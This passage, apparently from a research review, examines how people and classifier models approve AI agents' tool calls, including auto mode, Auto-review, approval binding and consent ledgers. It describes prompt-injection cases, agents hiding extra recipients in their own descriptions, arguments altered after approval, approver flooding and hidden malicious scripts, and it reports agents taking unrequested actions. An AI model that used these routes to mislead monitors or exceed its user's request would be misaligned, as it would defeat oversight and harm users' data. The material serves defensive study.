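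These numbers measure whether people noticed a manipulated result, not whether they would refuse a call. They are also not fully consistent. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, and one comparison counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack. The exact rates deserve less weight than the finding that most people noticed nothing.

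Technical expertise did not help. Among those who saw only the notice, 6.8% of the professionals with advanced technical knowledge noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", although the difference is only a few people. They suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's work but trusted the process behind it.

People do much better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight.

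This is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, and several differences between the two designs could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. More than one in three actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to keep looking. Even so, 12 of the 34 participants approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete, although the prompt described exactly what would happen. Some people apparently approve an unrequested action because it seems useful or harmless, and more attention would not change their answer.

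Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the developer in the example above would spend about 44 hours answering 20,000 prompts and would stop one or two dangerous calls.

People often do not realise how little they are checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but when the automatic checks still passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident in the result. A permission prompt is closer to the case with no visible failure, since a call to delete the wrong record gives no error before it runs. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, users said they checked an agent closely at first and stopped once it had done well for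 a while.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which is not a reliable difference.

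In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more calls. Developers reported their own habits, and those who click by reflex may not remember how often they do it.

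### How prompts lead to standing permissions

Users who get too many prompts can also turn some of them off. In Claude Code, a user can write an *allow-rule*, which lets every command that matches a pattern run without approval. Someone tired of approving a test script might allow any command that begins with `python`. The rule then covers every Python program the agent writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, because the host checks only how the command begins.

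By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, the program through which an agent runs system commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of active users let the agent run arbitrary code without asking if the figures cover all of them, and about a quarter do if the figures cover only those with a rule.

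About 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. If dangerous calls were spread evenly across sessions, two or three of the ten in the earlier example would run without a prompt. A person who catches 13.6% of the rest would stop about one. Allow-rules would further reduce the number stopped.

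Turning off approval prompts can be reasonable when something else limits the damage. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention to requests when the agent runs in a sandbox, but others accept the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Another category consists of 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but gave the user no clear idea of what it would do to the files. People tend to report things that went wrong, so these counts cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

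Asking people to set rules before the work starts does not solve the problem by itself. Yan had another 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Under those rules, they were asked about 199 unrequested actions and approved 133. They saw fewer prompts than the participants who were asked about every action, yet they blocked less. Yan cannot say why, because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

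A broad allow-rule also stays in the user's settings after the task she wrote it for is done. Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because those commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. But the rules take effect again when she switches back to approving calls herself.

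## What does a reviewer need to see to judge a call?

Even someone who reads every prompt will approve a harmful call if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. The prompt may hide or paraphrase the arguments, so the employee reads "Send the totals to the auditor" when the call also includes a second recipient. It may also show every argument exactly when the harm lies in something the agent did earlier. Suppose the employee told the agent to send the auditor only the totals, but the supplier's note led it to copy raw invoice rows into `totals.csv`. The call to `send_file` has the right path and a permitted recipient, but it sends the data she said to leave out.

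Trusted code can fix the first problem by displaying the exact call. The second also requires some account of where the file came from.

### When the agent describes its own call

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example of a misleading description. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to another address and describes the email correctly except for the copy. The researchers showed this description to 15 current language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When the models saw a card listing every argument in the tool call, all 15 refused.

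Elicitation can have the same weakness, because the server writes the question. Kodathala and colleagues tested a server that requested approval for a payment of 10 to one account, then for a payment of 10,000 to another. The two approval requests were identical byte for byte, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification tells servers to handle sensitive interactions on a separate web page instead of in a form, but an honest server that uses a form still has to include the amount and the account in its question.

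### Binding an approval to one call

Under European payment rules, the code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee that the customer sees, and changing either one makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that applies this idea to tool calls. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its call to a *gateway*, a separate machine that acts as the executor. It may add an explanation in its own words.
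2. The gateway puts the call in a standard form, for example by writing file paths out in full, and computes a *digest*, a short string that changes if any argument changes.
3. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The gateway's own code produces the card that the user sees, working from the stored call. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
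5. If the user approves, their phone signs the digest together with the reference number and a random value that the gateway uses only once.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, their digest does not match and the gateway refuses.

In outline, the approval is

```
digest   = SHA-256(standard form of the call)
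approval = signature(SHA-256(digest, reference number, one-time value))
```

so an approval to send `totals.csv` to the auditor is useless for any other file or recipient.

Step 4 is *trusted rendering*, which is needed because the attacker still chooses the values on the card. The gateway replaces invisible characters with visible markers, since a long run of them could push the harmful part of an argument off the screen. It lists every recipient in the title and flags new ones. It puts argument names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the card, so that an argument named "Verified by client" doesn't look like the gateway's own statement.

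Many agent toolkits do not bind approvals in this way. Kodathala and colleagues could test binding in eight toolkits. Three kept the approved call fixed, and a fourth did so unless someone could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, the arguments could change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. To exploit this, an attacker needs access to the saved run or to the interface that resumes it, so control of the model's output alone may not be enough.

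### What the tests of binding found

Kodathala and colleagues tested the gateway using language models and simple programs that imitate a reader, with error rates that the researchers assumed. No human reviewers took part, so the results can show what a design makes possible, but not how often people would catch an attack.

Binding gave the clearest result. The researchers tried four attacks that happen after the user approves something: changing the arguments, reusing the approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and none succeeded against the gateway.

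They also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. The proof that a call runs only if the user approved it depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, an attacker cannot register a device in the user's name first, and the page that displays the card behaves as designed. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

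The results depend heavily on the assumption about what the user reads. The researchers replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with an agent that lied about what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the approval prompt with the task perfectly, 54% of attacks succeeded if the agent wrote the prompt and 3% if the gateway did. When the approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% succeeded whichever of them wrote the prompt. Removing the explanation from the gateway's prompt reduced this to 5%.

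Removing the explanation was unnecessary for the language models. Across 15 models, the share of attacks refused rose from 30% with the agent's description to 98% with the card. The share of harmless calls refused also rose, from none to 16%. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders such as "report placeholder" as message text that the models then refused to send. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

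Using a phone for approval brought no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. But none of the experiments had the attacker take over that machine's display, which is when a separate device should help. Attacks that flooded a simulated approver with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of prompts, because each prompt is another chance for a mistake.

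### When the harm lies in earlier steps

A bound approval guarantees that the agent sends `invoices/2026/totals.csv` to the auditor and nobody else, but the employee still can't tell from the path that the file contains raw rows. The path also doesn't fix the file's contents, so to prevent later changes the executor must include a digest of the file itself. Shell commands have a similar problem. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

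*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the invoice case a *cumulative authorization failure*, in which a call that is permitted by itself completes something the user has forbidden. As a remedy, it proposes an approval interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact call, and states the combined effect of that call and the earlier steps. For the invoices, the ledger would state that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. The employee can open the recorded events behind this statement, but the interface does not show whether the call breaks her rule.

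The researchers compared the ledger with three simpler interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Every participant approved or denied 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Two-thirds of the unsafe actions were cumulative, and the rest were recognisable from the call itself.

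| What the interface showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original policy and a log of events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
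| The same facts, organised around the consequence (the ledger) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

About three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information, and the rest from organising it. The evidence that organising the information reduced unsafe approvals is weak. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced them by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People did decide about five seconds faster with the ledger.

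The ledger also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

These percentages probably overstate how well people would do at work. Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of the unsafe actions, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. As in Yan's experiment, unwanted actions were common (half of the total) and prompts were few (12 per person). The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and do not say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random.

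### What the extra information costs

The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the ledger. At 100 prompts a day, the ledger would raise total decision time from about 27 minutes to 55.

Whether the extra 28 minutes are worthwhile depends on how often dangerous calls occur. If one call in 2,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, the reviewer meets one every 20 working days. At the study's rates, the ledger would help her stop one more dangerous call about every 65 days, after some 30 hours of extra reading. She would also refuse about six more harmless calls each day. That might be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a production database, but it is far too much work to save a duplicate invoice that someone can restore from a backup. The full history therefore makes most sense for a small number of serious calls, and something else has to identify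 them.

### Using the same records to block a call

The software behind the ledger can block calls without asking anyone. It records each tool call and its effects directly and does not rely on the agent's account. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats everything the agent read to produce it as part of the file's ancestry:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

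A legitimate file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, since the agent had to add them up. The monitor therefore needs a policy that covers permitted transformations as well as permitted files and recipients. It checks the pending action against that policy and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record of earlier steps is incomplete.

Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor on 24 attack scenarios they had not used to develop it. They ran each scenario five times with each of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and compared approving every call with blocking both violations and unknowns. With the Llama model, unsafe effects occurred in 52 of 120 runs (43.3%) when every call was approved and in 6 of 120 (5.0%) with blocking. With the Qwen model, they fell from 58 to 7. Blocking also stopped some legitimate work, and each model completed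 four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

These results depend on the monitor having a complete record of what the agent does and a written user policy it can apply. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor detected only 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%, and the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks because the gate blocked so many unknown cases. An attack designed with the monitor in mind raised the number of unsafe effects with the Llama model from 6 to 12. The attacker in this test could not change its strategy in response to the monitor, so a real attacker might do better.

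Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate should decide the clear cases and send the unknown ones to a person, with a note of what is missing. Only a few calls would then need the slower review. However, if the monitor wrongly classified a violation as allowed, the call would go through without the reviewer seeing it.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

A summary saves the reviewer work only if she can rely on it, and a clear summary may persuade her of something false. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent's answers to research questions were correct. Each person judged four answers with a standard display, which listed the agent's steps and screenshots, and four with a new one. The new display added a checklist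 of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard display and 37 of 48 with the new one, which is not a meaningful improvement. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the size of this difference in confidence is very uncertain, and its interval only just excludes zero.

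The checklist itself may be one cause. The researchers based it on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met received a green tick. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this error by using recorded events, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better than it did for people who saw the log. But every consequence statement in that study was correct, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether people notice when the ledger is wrong.

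Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied finished answers. A reviewer at an approval prompt has even less to go on because the action has not happened yet. In their earlier test of three other displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The employee could make the same mistake if the agent gives a plausible reason for sending a file.

### Approving a plan, a call or a session

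The reviewer's task also depends on how much each approval covers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes a *plan preview*, which shows the intended workflow before the agent does anything consequential, from *step confirmation*, which stops the agent before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

Reviewing a plan takes one decision and lets the employee correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm. She may also see the plan before the agent has opened the supplier's note. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But a plan to "total the invoices and send the result to the auditor" could mean sending either the correct file or the one with raw rows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level tool-call argument.

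No study appears to have compared plan approval with call approval on the same dangerous actions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their first study, 12 people used an agent that let them edit its plan and asked for approval before irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers point out that an agent makes many assumptions at points nobody can predict during planning.

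Showing the plan and the actions together may not solve this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, but the display split their attention between the plan and the live actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping actions under the goals they serve and asking the user to step in when the terms of the task change. An added recipient would then stand out as a change to what she had agreed to. But the software would have to detect such changes reliably, and an agent that has followed the supplier's note can't be trusted to report them.

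A session-wide permission covers calls the agent has not yet written, so the reviewer can judge only the type of action. Such a permission can also be hard to withdraw. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but a reopened old session still had it. Codex could let a model review actions in place of the user, but only for all tools in the session at once. Of 21 proposed permission systems they also surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

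The closest experimental evidence on broad permissions comes from Yan's study, in which people who set rules in advance blocked less than people who approved each action, by 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The rules directly caused little of this gap, since only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead ran under an "allow" rule. The rules also did not reliably save time over 18 actions once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

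A standing permission can cover much less than a whole session. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built lets a user tick "allow similar" when approving a call. The permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and has a limited number of uses. It allows some variation in free text and in amounts up to a cap, but never in the recipient, account or file path. In the simulations, this helped an approver who read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient. The success rate of an attack that tried to reuse the permission for a new recipient fell from 20% to zero, because the gateway caught every change. For an approver who accepted 30% of cards without reading them, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later calls.

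## Can a second model do the approving?

More detailed approval prompts take longer to read, and few people will study hundreds of them a day, so some hosts let a second model decide. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%, but those commands were clearly dangerous. In real use, the model must also judge calls that are harmful only because the user never asked for them, and calls that an attacker may have worded to get past it.

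### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode shows how such a system works. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a call, refuse it or force an approval prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory, with some exceptions for protected files.
3. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the second model, the classifier.
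4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach.

In a host that worked this way, the office agent's `search_files` would run at once, while `send_file` and `delete_record` would go to the classifier.

The classifier Anthropic described in March has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the model gets the same text again in the second stage, with instructions to reason before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs. The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs, followed by a few exceptions. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

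Each block comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It also denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict. These safeguards are weakest in an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a run at the block limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an agent under an attacker's control could keep trying.

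### Why the classifier gets only part of the conversation

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue for a bad call, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also removes tool results because an attacker's text enters through them. If the supplier's note led the office agent to try to send the payroll file to a stranger, the classifier would not see the note. It would compare the call with the employee's request for invoice totals and find that the two don't match.

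Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the employee asks the agent to remove duplicates and the agent calls `delete_record` on invoice 4471, the number might come from a search result or the agent might have made it up. Claude Code now looks up some of the missing facts itself. For instance, before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, it checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, so anyone who can change that file can add text to the classifier's input.

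Auto mode does not meet the definition of a security boundary, because an attacker who dictates the next tool call also writes part of what the classifier reads. Removing tool results from the classifier's input takes away the easiest way to mislead it, but the attacker can still search for a harmful call that resembles what the user asked for. A separate scan of tool results warns the agent about suspected injections, which makes the agent harder to hijack, but the scan can also miss attacks.

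### The trade between two kinds of error

The March post reports how often each stage was wrong on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can release a call but never catch one that the filter let through. The share of dangerous calls missed by the whole system is therefore

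missed = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

where *m* is the share that the filter misses and *r* is the share of flagged dangerous calls that the second stage releases. The table implies that *r* is about 11% for overeager actions and 4% for leaks. The second stage also releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter flags. It removes nearly all the false alarms, but accounts for more than half of the dangerous calls that get through.

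Whether that is a good exchange depends on how rare dangerous calls are. The developer in the earlier example has an agent that makes 20,000 calls in 100 working days, ten of them dangerous. At the March rates, the filter alone would stop about 9.3 of the ten and wrongly block 1,700 harmless calls, or 17 a day. With the second stage, auto mode would stop 8.3 and wrongly block about 80. The second stage would therefore let through one more dangerous call and prevent about 1,600 needless refusals. Even then, about ten in every eleven blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic can tolerate this because a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once and doesn't interrupt the user.

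The 17% is the most relevant of these figures and the least certain. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The classifier also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

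### Why the misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

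The current documentation describes a strict standard for consent. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. By this standard, "delete the duplicates" would not authorise the office agent to delete invoice 4471, but "delete invoice 4471" would. Anthropic gives no error rate for these rules.

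The classifier also enforces prohibitions stated in the conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check, so a prohibition can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program's own code enforces.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a second model more sparingly. The agent works inside a sandbox, and the second model reviews only the agent's requests to do something the sandbox forbids. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals the agent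 found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Codex also takes the opposite approach to what the second model reads. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, without changing anything. Such a reviewer could confirm that invoice 4471 appeared in a search for duplicates, but it would also read the supplier's note.

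Trębacz and colleagues report that, in synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of calls caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside sites. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, which they say is mostly because the reviewer judged the additional cases not serious enough to refuse. The 90.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real overeager actions, since the two companies used different cases.

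OpenAI does not claim that Auto-review is a security boundary. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. Codex limits retries by stopping the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

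### Tests against attackers

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate both products, and published the results in August. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
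|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

These results are weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two to prevent. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model. The reviewer's effect is clearer in Codex, where successes fell from about 137 in 720 attempts with full access to 42 with the reviewer. But full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference.

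Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against either reviewer, so an attacker who adapted to auto mode might succeed more often. The comparison between companies may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote.

A pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had no access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those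 it had previously caught. Apollo designed its attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. An attacker may also get several tries. With three independent attempts at a 7% miss rate, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time.

In the flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic doesn't explain what made its systems flag a session. If a blocked action was enough to flag one, the auto-mode group would include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which alone would make its rate look lower.

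### Doubts about the results

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Researchers at the AI Now Institute reported in 2026 that safeguards on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI failed to stop an injection attack.

Willison's most specific worry is a malicious software package. A project's instructions for running its tests might tell the agent to first download some files with a small tool that steals data. The command looks like routine preparation, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

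A test at Singapore Management University supports his point about hidden code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, differing only in the tool's code. The researchers ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, but with an open-weight model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the test measures auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

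Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 14.8% on SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks in which the danger is often easier to see. Auto mode instructs the classifier to examine any script the agent has written before running it. But that doesn't help when the script was already in the project, because its contents never appear in a tool call.

The researchers' own system, Caper, judges what a command does. It works as follows:

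1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with network access switched off.
2. It records which files changed, what the command printed and whether it tried to connect to anything.
3. An approving model reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

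Replacing Claude Code's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same two models, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-code tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Making the approving model stricter would not have achieved this. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' own test program, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had the full conversation but no report of effects, and 1.0% when it had the report. Asking the model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

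The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-code tasks, and none of the attacks tried to evade Caper. Malicious code might detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until later. The method also works only for effects Caper can undo. It could try out a script that deletes files, but it can't undo an email sent by the office agent's `send_file`.

### Can a model stand in for the user's intent?

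Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must remain part of these decisions however good the second model becomes. They give five reasons:

- The user's request is the standard for judging each call, and requests are usually imprecise.
- Some of what the judge needs to know, such as how much risk the user will accept, is not in the conversation at all, and no model can recover it.
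- An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the judge in the same way.
- A user who writes a rule or approves an action states her intent directly, which is more reliable than having a model infer it.
- Companies that build agents have independently chosen to rely on people.

Auto mode's record supports the first reason, since most of the misses Anthropic examined concerned what an imprecise request had authorised. The second reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The third applies only partly to auto mode, because its classifier doesn't read the text that misled the agent.

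The fourth conflates rules with approval clicks. A rule that lets the agent read only one folder expresses the user's intent, and code can enforce it exactly, but a click on "allow" may express very little, given how often the testers approved clearly dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that approval prompts tire people out and call the current forms of human participation broken. To the objection that human approval cannot scale, they answer that browser makers once faced the same problem with security warnings. Better wording, fewer warnings and safer defaults made people more likely to heed them. Similar changes may work for agents too, but that doesn't show that a click is reliable now.

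The fifth reason rests on a survey of 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions, 16 let them limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None used *intent anchoring*, Wang and colleagues' term for checking the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request.

This count was already doubtful when they made it, because Claude Code was one of the 21 products and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March. Auto mode uses a classifier that compares each call with the user's messages, which closely fits their definition. They may have left it out because it was an optional preview, or counted it as a form of approval, since they admit that the line between the two categories is blurred.

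The count is certainly out of date. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found on 12 November that interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though unattended runs did not. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Codex offers Auto-review as an option, and Yao and colleagues found that Qwen Code uses a classifier to decide when to ask for approval.

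It is thus no longer accurate to say that companies avoid automated judges. But their use doesn't prove that the judges are good enough, because companies also want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Wang and colleagues' second reason still holds. A classifier can block the deletion of invoice 4471 until the employee names that invoice. But if she names it by mistake, the call matches her request exactly, and the classifier has no basis for blocking it.

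## How should the executor check arguments a model has written?

Suppose the office marks a voided invoice by adding "-v" to its number, and an employee asks the agent to find the voided invoices for 2026. The agent calls `search_files` with the pattern `-v` and the folder `invoices/2026`. Both the employee and a classifier would approve this call, because it is what she asked for. But if the executor passes the pattern carelessly to a search program, the search can return the contents of the payroll folder.

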